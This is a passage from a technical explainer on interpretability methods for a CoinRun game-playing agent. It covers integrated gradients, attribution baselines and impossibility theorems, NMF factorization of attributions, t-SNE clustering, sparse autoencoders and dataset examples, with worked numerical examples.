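$$F(a_1, a_2) = 0.5 + 0.4\,a_1 - 0.3\,a_1 a_2$$

A coin alone adds 0.4 to the estimate. An enemy subtracts 0.3, but only when there is a coin for it to guard. On a frame with both, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and the estimate is 0.6, which is 0.1 above $F(0,0) = 0.5$.

The derivative for the coin unit is $0.4 - 0.3\,a_2$, and for the enemy unit it is $-0.3\,a_1$. On the line from zero, both activations equal $\alpha$, so

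$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (0.4 - 0.3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.25 \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (-0.3\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.15$$

The researchers approximated the integral by averaging the derivatives at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. The next table shows the result, along with gradient times activation.

| Method | Coin unit | Enemy unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
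| Integrated gradients, ten points | 0.235 | −0.165 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

Gradient times activation attributes the full loss of 0.3 to each of the two units, so the attributions sum to a negative number even though the value estimate rose. Integrated gradients attributes half of the loss to each unit.

The ten-point version misses 0.03 of the 0.10 because its points average 0.55 instead of 0.5, which gives too much weight to the end of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change, and advise checking the sum and adding points if it is off. This small function needs 60 points to get that close. Ten points would be exact here if they were placed at the middle of each tenth of the line (0.05, 0.15 and so on), though not for every function.

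Integrated gradients do not predict the effect of removing one unit. Silencing the enemy unit raises the estimate by 0.30, from 0.6 to 0.9, while its score is −0.15. Silencing the coin unit lowers the estimate by 0.10, while its score is 0.25. Gradient times activation predicts both changes correctly, but only because $F$ is linear in each unit when the other is held fixed.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, measured this kind of error in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They selected the tenth of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from those produced by a black image, and reset them to the black-image values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for integrated gradients with ten steps,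 255.7 with a hundred steps, and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the difference from the black image. It was 145.7 for DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer. More steps therefore don't solve the problem, and scores that add up correctly over the whole layer can still be wrong for part of it. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against assuming that the plain gradient will do as well on other networks.

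### Why this path and not another

The interaction is split equally because the path is a straight line. If the path switched on the coin unit first and then the enemy unit, the coin would score 0.40 and the enemy −0.30. In the opposite order, the coin would score 0.10 and the enemy 0. Both pairs sum to 0.10, so completeness alone can't determine which is right.

Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, which economists developed for sharing costs and which SHAP approximates. It agrees with integrated gradients in this example, but the two can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller all along the line, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, call the choice between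 these answers somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by stating properties that an attribution should have. One is that two networks with the same outputs for every input should get the same attributions, however their layers are built. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Beylier and colleagues used on Atari agents, lacks this property. Another is that two interchangeable inputs with equal values should get equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each singling out integrated gradients within a certain class of methods.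 These proofs give good reasons for a convention about how to share credit, but they don't show that a trained network divides its calculation in the same way.

### The zero baseline, good news and bad news

The baseline is what the frame is compared with. In the two-unit example, suppose the line starts from a coin without an enemy, where $F(1,0) = 0.9$. The coin unit stays at 1 along the whole line, so its score is 0, and the enemy unit gets −0.30. The coin no longer gets any credit, even though the frame and the network haven't changed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several baselines for image classifiers and links the choice to what it means for a feature to be missing.

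For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend starting from a black image, which contains no objects and usually produces an output near zero. In CoinRun, however, a black frame isn't neutral, because the squares in its top left corner would show the character moving left and down at full speed. Starting from zero activation in layer 2b avoids this, since zero means that the layer's detectors are inactive, not that the pixels are black. But every real frame contains walls, a character and velocity squares, so probably no frame makes the whole layer inactive. The values of $F$ near the start of the line may therefore reflect conditions that never occurred in training.

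The researchers chose zero as the baseline because it worked well in practice and because $F(0)$ is of the same order as the average value estimate. A positive score therefore raises the estimate above a roughly ordinary level, and a negative score lowers it. The only reward is for the coin, so the researchers read positive scores as good news about reaching it and negative scores as bad news. The scores would be harder to interpret if the baseline's output were near zero. A strong agent's estimates are mostly high, so the scores would have to account for nearly the whole estimate and would be mostly positive.

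A silent unit always gets a score of zero because the formula multiplies by $a_i$. A silent enemy detector therefore scores zero even if the absence of enemies is the reason for a high value estimate. Measuring activations relative to each unit's average would give silent units nonzero scores, but those scores would be harder to show as objects on a frame.

Another option is to gradually change a baseline image into the real frame and use the activations that each intermediate image produces. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced this method as conductance, and Shrikumar and colleagues proved that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients along the curve that the activations trace. Every point on this curve comes from an actual image, although the images are unusual, such as very dark frames. Both methods are complete, but their paths and baselines differ, so they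 can give the same unit different scores.

### From the value estimate to an action

The same calculation works for any output of the network. For an action $b$, one replaces $F$ with the function $F_b$ that maps the activations of layer 2b to the logit $z_b$. The scores then sum to $z_b(x) - F_b(0)$.

A single logit is a poor target, because a unit that raises all nine logits equally doesn't change the policy. It is better to attribute the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

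$$z_b - z_c = \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi(c \mid x)}$$

Integrated gradients are linear, so one can calculate the scores for each logit and subtract them to get the scores for the difference. If an enemy unit has a score of 0.8 for up-right and 0.3 for right, its score for the difference is 0.5. Since $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, this corresponds to about 65% higher odds of up-right against right. Shrikumar and colleagues made a similar correction for their digit classifier by subtracting each neuron's average score over all classes.

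CoinRun's controls add two complications. The probability of waiting is split across the three do-nothing actions, so comparing "right" with only one of them understates how likely the agent is to wait. A jump is delayed until the next action that isn't upward, so one has to look at both the frame on which the agent chose "up" and the later frame on which the character leaves the ground.

A value attribution doesn't explain the agent's choice of action, because the last layer computes the value estimate and the nine action logits as separate weighted sums of the same 512 units. A box may affect whether the agent jumps or walks past, yet leave the value unchanged if both moves are equally safe. A large negative score on an enemy means that the enemy lowers the estimate, but the agent might respond by jumping, waiting or running on. Even attributing the logits would explain only the action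 probabilities, not which action is sampled from them.

### Oddities in the CoinRun attributions

The researchers warned that the attributions in their network had some strange properties, one of which is that a few positions account for most of the total. On one hand-picked frame, after they used NMF to combine the 32 channels into four groups, ten pairs of position and group accounted for more than 80% of the total, counting positive and negative scores alike. Layer 2b has up to 1,024 positions, so there were up to 4,096 such pairs. They suggest that the network recognises objects by small, specific arrangements of pixels. In their interface for watching the agent play, they spread each score over nearby positions, so that a strong score covers a larger area. This makes the strengths of scores easier to compare but their positions less exact.

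Some scores also had unexpected signs. Coins usually had positive scores and enemies negative ones, but on the same frame the buzzsaw group had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. The researchers' best guess is collinearity. When two features nearly always appear together, training determines their joint effect but not how the network divides it between them. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Both give the correct increase on every training level, and they would differ only on a level with a coin but no long wall, or a long wall but no coin.

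If this explanation is correct, the method isn't at fault. The second network does subtract a point for the wall, so the negative score from integrated gradients is accurate. It would be a mistake to conclude from that score that the network treats long walls as a danger. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated, which might explain why the buzzsaw has both positive and negative attribution, though the researchers didn't claim to have shown this.

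Attributions were strangest and hardest to trust on frames with extreme outputs, which are the frames that matter most to someone looking for the agent's mistakes. On one such frame, the network responded to the character as if it were a buzzsaw, and the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single timestep. Most groups had large positive and large negative scores on this frame. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that features might interact in more complicated ways than usual. A large part of the attribution also fell outside the groups. They suspected this was because they had computed the groups from thousands of equally weighted frames, so a few unusual frames had little influence. The ten-point approximation may also have introduced error, and comparing the sum of the scores with $V(x) - F(0)$ on that frame would measure it.

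### The impossibility theorems

Even exact scores can mislead anyone who uses them to predict the network's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They consider the use of attribution to decide between two claims about a network, such as that its output would rise or that it would fall if one feature increased slightly.

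One unit is enough to show why this can fail. Suppose that $a = 1$ on the current frame and consider two possible networks:

$$F_1(a) = 0.5 + 0.1\,a \qquad F_2(a) = 0.5 + 0.375\,a - 1.375\,\text{ReLU}(a - 0.8)$$

Both networks output 0.5 at $a = 0$ and 0.6 at $a = 1$. Since there is only one unit, completeness requires its score to be 0.10 in both networks. But raising the activation slightly above 1 increases the first network's output and decreases the second's, which peaks at 0.8 when $a = 0.8$ and then falls steeply. The score can't distinguish these two cases. The same problem occurs with many features, because a network can add up functions like these and, by linearity, their attributions add up too.

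The theorems rely on assumptions that allow such pairs to exist. The possible networks must be varied enough to include functions that bend between the baseline and the input. The baseline must also lie outside the region that the question is about, so that the function can offset its local behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily satisfy the first requirement. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can beat random guessing in the worst case. A rule's guaranteed success rates for networks whose output rises and for networks whose output falls add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The results also apply to searching for spurious features and for input changes that would give a better outcome.

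Gradient times activation isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it. Wherever $F$ is smooth and the slope isn't zero, the gradient correctly shows whether a small enough change raises or lowers $F$. It can be wrong about larger changes, such as an enemy disappearing.

The theorems apply to hidden-layer activations as well as pixels. In CoinRun, the function from layer 2b to the value estimate still contains two convolutional layers and two dense ones, all with ReLU, so its slope can change in many places. Adding up the scores of a group of channels doesn't avoid the problem, because the one-unit example works just as well if $a$ is the strength of a whole group. However, the theorems are about what a method can guarantee over all possible networks, and the CoinRun agent is one particular network. They don't show how often its scores are misleading, and they don't affect the total, which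 is still exactly $V(x) - F(0)$.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorems for relying on complicated functions with many bends. It proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which supports scoring groups in general but doesn't show that the CoinRun study used the right groups.

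Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the network repeatedly to answer it, which they say can work better than many complex attribution methods. For the two functions above, evaluating the output at $a = 0.9$ and $a = 1.1$ answers the question. In the CoinRun network, one could do the same by scaling a group of channels in layer 2b up or down and running only the layers after it. However, scaling activations, like blurring part of a frame, can put the network in a state that no real frame would produce. Attributions would still help by narrowing thousands of activations down to a few groups worth testing.

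## Reducing many channels to a few object directions

Integrated gradients score each activation in layer 2b separately, producing up to 32,768 scores per frame. The CoinRun researchers shortened this list with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which replaces the 32 numbers at each position with the strengths of a few fixed combinations of channels. These combinations are the directions, and each is a candidate object detector.

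### The procedure

The researchers let the trained agent play and sampled a few thousand observations, spaced out because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They ran each observation through the network, recorded the numbers at one layer, and flattened them into a table $M$ with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. For layer 2b, 3,000 observations would give about three million rows and 32 columns.

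NMF approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones, $M \approx UD$. The table $D$ has $k$ rows, which are the directions, and each row gives a weight to every channel. The table $U$ has $k$ columns and records how strongly each direction is present at each position. NMF chooses both tables to minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{r,c}\big(M_{rc} - (UD)_{rc}\big)^2 \qquad \text{with } U \ge 0 \text{ and } D \ge 0$$

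There is no formula for the best pair, so programs start from positive random numbers and improve them step by step. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), analysed a standard pair of updates:

$$D \leftarrow D \odot \frac{U^{\top} M}{U^{\top} U D} \qquad U \leftarrow U \odot \frac{M D^{\top}}{U D D^{\top}}$$

Both $\odot$ and the division work entry by entry. Each update multiplies an entry by a ratio that compares the data with the current approximation. Where the approximation is too small overall, the ratio exceeds 1 and the entry grows. The updates are gradient descent with a step size that cancels the usual subtraction, so positive entries never become negative. Lee and Seung proved that an update never increases the error. However, the updates can end at a solution that is not the best one, and different random starts can lead to different directions.

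To analyse a new frame, one keeps $D$ fixed and repeats only the update for $U$. This gives $k$ maps of the frame, each showing where one direction is active. Because $D$ stays the same, each direction is the same combination of channels on every frame.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has only three channels, and the table has four rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

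The first direction, $(2,1,0)$, combines the first two channels in a ratio of two to one, and the second, $(0,0,3)$, uses only the third channel. The first row of the table contains the first direction once, the second row contains it twice, the third row contains the second direction, and the last row contains both. If the first direction responds to coins and the second to enemies, the last row is a position where the network responds to both coins and enemies.

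The strengths depend on the scale of the directions. Replacing $(2,1,0)$ with $(4,2,0)$ and halving its strengths gives the same table, so the directions need a common scale before their strengths can be compared.

Suppose a new frame has a position with activations $(3,1,3)$, and the program starts from strengths of 1 and 2. The first strength becomes $1 \times 7/5 = 1.4$ and the second becomes $2 \times 9/18 = 1$. These are already the best values, because the two directions share no channels. The reconstruction is $(2.8, 1.4, 3)$, leaving a residual of $(0.2, -0.4, 0)$ that no mixture of the two directions can remove.

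### What non-negativity adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the more common way to reduce a table of numbers. It subtracts the average row and finds the directions along which the rows vary most. For the four rows above, the first component is about $(0.66, 0.33, -0.68)$ and accounts for 85% of the variance. The second is about $(0.61, 0.30, 0.73)$. The two components rebuild the table exactly, as NMF does, but neither matches a single pattern. A high score on the first component means more of the coin pattern and less of the enemy pattern, and a high score on the second means more of both.

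NMF can only add directions together, so one direction can't cancel part of another. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) describes the directions as building blocks for this reason. On images of faces, the building blocks look like ears, noses, mouths and hairlines, according to *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014). Activations suit NMF because ReLU has already set their negative values to zero. PCA can rebuild a row with negative activations, which the layer could never produce.

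These advantages cost some accuracy, because PCA has the lowest squared error of any method with the same number of directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured the difference on image classifiers. They applied PCA, NMF and k-means, which assigns each row to a single cluster, to the last layer before the output. They used ten classes of photographs with 16,000 images each. To test stability, they repeated the extraction on subsets of 1,000 images, matched up the resulting directions and compared them. These are the results for the network ResNet50:

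| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths equal to zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions change much less from one subset to another. K-means is even more stable, but it can't represent a position with two objects, such as the last row of the example. Two other classifiers gave the same ranking on all three measures. PCA is still more convenient in one way, because its first four components are the same whether one keeps four or eight, while NMF may find different directions for each number.

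### Factoring attributions instead of activations

The CoinRun researchers tried NMF on both the activations of layer 2b and its attributions to the value function, and found that attributions worked better, particularly with few directions. NMF minimises squared error, so large values that occur at many positions have the most influence on the directions it finds. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 5 at 100 positions, and a coin channel has an activation of 1 at a single position. The squares add up to 2,500 for the wall and 1 for the coin, so a single direction would describe the wall. Now suppose each wall position contributes 0.001 to the value estimate and the coin contributes 0.03. The squared attributions add up to 0.0001 for the wall and 0.0009 for the coin, so a single direction would describe the coin.

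The directions the researchers found fit this explanation. Going by their labels, four or five of the 16 directions from activations responded to the ends of platforms, and others responded to walls, steps, boxes and the edges of the screen. With only four directions from attributions, the researchers labeled them buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. None of the 16 activation directions had a label for enemies moving left, although these enemies come towards a character running right.

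Attributions can be negative, so NMF can't factor them directly. The researchers split each row into two non-negative rows, one with the positive attributions and one with the sizes of the negative ones. For example, the row $(0.04, 0.02, -0.03)$ becomes

$$(0.04,\ 0.02,\ 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,\ 0,\ 0.03)$$

This doubles the number of rows and keeps the number of columns. The directions have no sign, so the same buzzsaw direction can describe both positive and negative attributions. Scaling each direction so that its weights add up to 1 turns the directions of the small example into $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The positive row then has a strength of 0.06 on the first direction, and the negative row has a strength of 0.03 on the second. The difference, 0.03, is the sum of the original row. With this scaling, a strength is the amount of the value estimate that the direction accounts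 for at that position.

The split also stops NMF from finding that two channels belong together when one always raises the estimate at positions where the other lowers it, because their scores now sit in separate rows. The researchers mention the alternative of putting the negative parts in extra columns, which would keep those scores together. The example would become a single row, $(0.04, 0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0.03)$. But a buzzsaw detector that sometimes raises the estimate and sometimes lowers it might then need two directions.

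Directions found by factoring attributions are also specific to one output. If that output is the value function, NMF could miss an object that affects only the choice of action. To explain actions, one could instead factor attributions to the differences between logits.

### Why the directions were nearly single channels

With both activations and attributions, most of the directions were close to one-hot, with nearly all of their weight on one channel. This is probably because the channels of this layer seldom respond together in a fixed ratio. In the extreme case where no two channels are ever active at the same position, the columns of the table don't overlap, and the best $k$ directions are exactly the $k$ channels with the largest sums of squares. PCA without subtracting the average would find the same directions. Attributions come close to this case because most of the total attribution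 falls on a few positions and channels.

In CoinRun, NMF therefore mostly selected channels rather than recombining them. A much simpler method might have produced a similar list, such as summing the squared attributions of each of the 32 channels and keeping the four or eight channels with the highest totals. Most of the separation between coins, buzzsaws and enemies already existed in the trained network.

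The researchers made the same kind of interface for every convolutional layer, but had much more trouble finding interpretable directions outside layer 2b. The early layers seemed to respond mostly to memorised colour arrangements, and the later ones to mixtures of several objects. If NMF could separate those mixtures, it would have found clear objects in the later layers too. The CoinRun results are therefore good evidence that layer 2b has channels for particular objects, but weak evidence that NMF can find objects in a network that spreads them over many channels.

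### How many directions to use

Researchers have to choose how many directions NMF produces. They used four for one illustrated frame, eight to compare agents trained differently, and 16 to survey the activations. With too few, one direction has to cover different things, which may be why the character and enemies moving right shared one. With 16, several labels appeared twice, including "left end of platform" and "right end of platform".

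One way to choose the number of directions is to repeat the factorization with different random starts and different frames, as Fel and colleagues did with photographs, and keep a number for which the same directions return. This is more useful than comparing squared errors, because the best achievable error never rises as directions are added. With 32 directions for 32 channels, each channel can have its own direction, so the error is zero even though NMF has reduced nothing.

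### What the directions leave out

The residual is the part of the attribution that the directions don't explain. The CoinRun interface displays it as an extra feature, so viewers can see when the named directions account for only part of the attribution. The residual's sum can understate its size, because positive and negative parts cancel. In the small example, the residual $(0.2, -0.4, 0)$ sums to $-0.2$, but its absolute values add up to 0.6.

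NMF minimizes the total squared error across frames, which helps explain why the residual was often large on frames with extreme outputs. A frame with attributions three times as large as usual contributes nine times as much to this total. Among 3,000 frames, that is still only 0.3%, so fitting the frame poorly adds little to the total error. Sampling more of the unusual frames would help, but some directions would then describe rare events instead of ordinary play. The sample also comes from the agent's own play, and because the agent rarely fails, few frames show the moments before a death.

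Sampling also affects which patterns NMF can separate. In the small example, the correct directions are the only exact solution (apart from their scale and order), because some rows contain one pattern alone. If the table had only the rows $(4,2,3)$ and $(2,1,3)$, the directions $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ would still fit exactly, but so would the two rows themselves, and NMF could return either pair. A coin and a long wall at the end of a level are easier to separate, because they usually occupy different positions and therefore different rows. But the enemies in CoinRun all leave white trails, so a direction labelled "enemy" might respond partly or entirely to the trail.

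Flattening the table discards where each row came from, so NMF would find the same directions if the rows were shuffled. It therefore can't find a relation such as "a buzzsaw to the right of the character", or use the fact that an object covers several neighbouring positions. It also assumes that a channel means the same thing everywhere on the screen. In CoinRun this is sometimes false, because some channels respond to the velocity squares in the top left corner and to an unrelated object elsewhere. Applying the directions to a frame restores the positions, but a single direction still covers both the squares and the other object.

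### Maps of whole frames

Before the CoinRun study, researchers usually reduced an agent's activations with t-SNE, which gives each frame a point on a two-dimensional map. t-SNE converts the distances between the original activations into probabilities that two frames are neighbours, then arranges the points so that distances on the map give similar probabilities. The earlier studies used each whole frame as one row of data, whereas NMF uses each position in a frame as a row, so the t-SNE maps group situations instead of isolating objects.

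Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), let a DQN agent play Space Invaders for two hours and used t-SNE to map its last hidden layer. Frames that looked alike mostly landed close together, but so did some frames that looked different and had similar values. Near the end of a level, for example, frames could share a region even though they differed in the orange bunkers, which shelter the player's ship but matter little by then. This suggests that the network ignores the bunkers in this situation. However, the researchers noticed the bunkers by comparing screenshots, and t-SNE gave no score for them.

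*Graying the black box* added detail by colouring the maps by game features. In Breakout, some clusters contained frames in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks, and others contained frames from after it had finished. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. In Seaquest, where the player rescues divers, frames with a collected diver formed separate clusters, but neither an available diver nor a collected one raised the value estimate. This suggests that the network detected collected divers even though they hardly affected its value estimate. However, the researchers had to write a program to count divers, and similar programs for the ball, the bricks and the oxygen supply, so the method couldn't reveal an object that nobody had thought to extract.

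Unlike NMF, t-SNE doesn't produce directions that we can attribute an output to or remove from the network. The axes of its map have no fixed meaning in terms of the hidden units, and standard t-SNE can't place a new frame without recalculating the map. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also points out that a map of one agent's activations doesn't show how to compare that agent with another. NMF has this problem too. Channel 7 of one network doesn't correspond to channel 7 of another, so someone has to match the two networks' directions by what they respond to.

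Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, tried to make the maps more stable. They added a small network that turns a PPO agent's features into two coordinates, which place each frame on a map. They also added eight points to the map, and each frame belongs to the cluster of its nearest point. They trained the network and the points along with the agent in four Procgen games, including CoinRun. On nearly 25,000 CoinRun frames, t-SNE's map changed greatly when they halved the number of frames or changed the random seed, but their own map stayed the same.

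This comparison favours the new method, because a network with fixed weights always gives a frame the same coordinates. A fairer test would retrain the agent and its map from another seed. The clusters are also partly a product of the method, because each frame's cluster number feeds back into the features that the policy uses, and the training makes the clusters denser. The agents still scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents, so this had little effect on how well they played.

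To test whether the clusters made sense, 15 people watched clips from Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja and rated statements such as "the clips of each cluster consistently display the same skill being performed" from 1 to 5. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5. A typical cluster in Ninja showed the character walking along a ledge and preparing to jump to a higher one. Another showed the agent approaching the mushroom at the end of the level, which earns the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that frames entered this cluster when the wall on the right came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode with the wall but no mushroom on the screen, the character went back and forth on a ledge for a long time. This suggests that the wall drives the behaviour, but the evidence comes from a few selected frames that may also have differed in other ways.

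*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* also used clusters, to compare five agents on CoinRun. The agents were DQN, PPO, ICM, RND and a version of RND with a transformer, a network that relates all parts of its input to one another. ICM and both versions of RND receive extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. After each agent had trained for a million steps, the study trained a separate variational autoencoder on the frames that agent had visited. This network compresses each frame to 32 numbers and rebuilds the frame from them. The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.46 for ICM, 0.42 for the transformer agent, 0.39 for RND, 0.34 for PPO and 0.28 for DQN.

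The study interprets these scores as a sign of how well each agent organises its internal representations. But the 32 numbers come from the autoencoder, which never receives activations from the agent. One could calculate the same score for a program that presses buttons at random. An agent that visits several distinct places will produce well-separated frames, whatever its network computes. The scores therefore describe where the agents went and give no direct evidence about which objects influenced their decisions.

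### Extracting concepts and scoring their importance

Fel and colleagues describe a general two-step scheme that covers many methods for image classifiers. The first step extracts concepts, which correspond to the directions in CoinRun, by approximating a table of activations as $UD$. PCA, k-means and NMF all do this, with different restrictions on $U$ and $D$. The second step scores how much each concept matters to the output. It rebuilds the activations from the concept strengths $u$, feeds them into the rest of the network, and applies an attribution method to the strengths instead of to the pixels or channels. The steps are separate because a concept can be important for rebuilding activations but not for the output. In their example, a classifier may detect the grass in a photograph of a St Bernard without using it to recognise the dog.

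The CoinRun study uses the same two components in the opposite order, calculating attributions first and extracting directions from them. The directions therefore describe what affected the value estimate, so fewer of them go to walls and platform ends. The attributions also come from the layer's actual activations. In the scheme of Fel and colleagues, the rest of the network processes a reconstruction, so the scores don't include the effect of whatever the reconstruction leaves out. However, extracting the directions first lets researchers use one set for the value function and all the actions.

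Fel and colleagues recommend the last layer before the output for both steps. Their measures improved towards the end of ResNet50, and they also have a mathematical reason. At that layer the output $y$ is a weighted sum of the activations, so with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the output for a reconstruction is

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction. Each concept contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In this case, integrated gradients, gradient times activation and occlusion all rank the concepts in the best possible order for a test that removes them one by one and records the output.

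This guarantee doesn't apply to layer 2b, because the layers after it can make the effect of one object depend on another. The guarantee would hold at the last hidden layer of the CoinRun network, but that layer is dense and has no positions, so a direction there can't show the researchers where an object is on the screen.

The scheme can also combine objects with maps of whole images. Fel and colleagues mapped images so that those with similar concept importances were close together. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Where the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. One could similarly group an agent's frames by the object that most affects the value estimate, and check in which group the agent fails most often.

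### More features than channels

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations as a sum of directions, and Fel and colleagues include it in the extraction step. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of game-playing agents. The main difference from the CoinRun method is that a sparse autoencoder usually has more directions, called features, than the layer has channels. For example, it might have 128 features for a layer with 32 channels.

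A layer may need more directions than it has channels because a network can respond to more patterns than it has channels, as long as few of them occur at once. Each pattern then corresponds to a combination of channels that overlaps with others, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two channels, and a coin produces the activations $(1,0)$, an enemy $(0,1)$ and a buzzsaw $(1,1)$. NMF with two directions reconstructs all three perfectly, but represents the buzzsaw as a coin plus an enemy. Allowing a third direction wouldn't help, because the error is already zero and a separate buzzsaw direction couldn't lower it.

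A sparse autoencoder adds a reason to prefer such a solution. It consists of an encoder, which calculates the strengths $f$ from the activations $a$, and a decoder, which adds up the features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wa + b) \qquad \hat a = \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

In a common version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

with every $d_j$ kept at length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges for the total strength of the active features. Another version simply limits how many features may be active at once. In the example, rebuilding the buzzsaw from the coin and enemy features costs $1 + 1 = 2$ units of strength. A separate feature in the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ does the same with a strength of 1.41. Training therefore favours three features over two. The encoder can recognise them by calculating

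$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1) \qquad f_3 = 1.41 \cdot \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

Only the first is active for the coin, only the second for the enemy and only the third for the buzzsaw.

The encoder computes the feature strengths for a new frame in one pass, whereas NMF has to solve a small minimisation problem for each position. A feature can also have negative weights, so it can lower some channels while it raises others. The researcher still has to choose the number of features and the penalty $\lambda$, and the penalty can create features for coincidences. If a coin and an enemy overlapped in the game, the two channels would again produce $(1,1)$, and the autoencoder would activate its buzzsaw feature.

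## Naming the directions and reading the agent's play

The CoinRun researchers labeled the NMF directions by hand, after looking at the parts of real frames that activated each one most strongly. They needed the frames because a direction's channel weights don't show whether it responds to coins, buzzsaws or the ends of platforms.

### Dataset examples

For each direction, the researchers picked the frames and positions where it was strongest in their sample of the agent's play, and cut out the patch of the frame around each position. These patches are the direction's dataset examples. The researchers limited how many could come from the same position to make the examples more varied.

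*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an earlier tool that does this for single channels. In a video of a Seaquest agent's activations, one unit in the third layer seemed to respond to submarines, and the patches that activated it most did show submarines. Some first-layer filters responded to the edges of the screen, which could help the network determine positions.

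A patch usually contains several things, so someone has to judge which of them matters. Four of the 16 labels for the CoinRun activation directions contain the word "or", as in "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one of those four ends in a question mark.

### One example for each screen position

A direction can respond to different things in different parts of the screen. The character is always in the centre, and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner. The researchers therefore made a second version of the dataset examples. For each position, they found the frame that activated the direction most strongly there, then arranged the resulting patches in a grid that matches the layout of the screen. They also limited how often the same frame could appear.

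For the coin direction, the left half of this grid is mostly blank because coins never appear in the left half of a frame. The examples in the right half show coins. Those in the top left corner show the horizontal velocity square when it is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed.

The label "coin" is therefore right for only part of the screen. A positive attribution in the corner means that the character's speed is favorable and has nothing to do with a coin. The network can still treat the two differently, because its dense layers have separate weights for each position. Removing this direction across the whole screen would deprive the agent of some information about both its speed and coins, so any change in its play would be hard to interpret.

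### Synthesizing an image instead

Dataset examples can't separate the cause of an activation from things that usually accompany it, such as an enemy from its white trail. Gradient-based feature visualization could in principle separate them, because it isn't limited to scenes from the game. It starts from an image $x$ of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way most increases a chosen activation $a(x)$:

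$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This works well on image classifiers such as GoogLeNet. On the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer.

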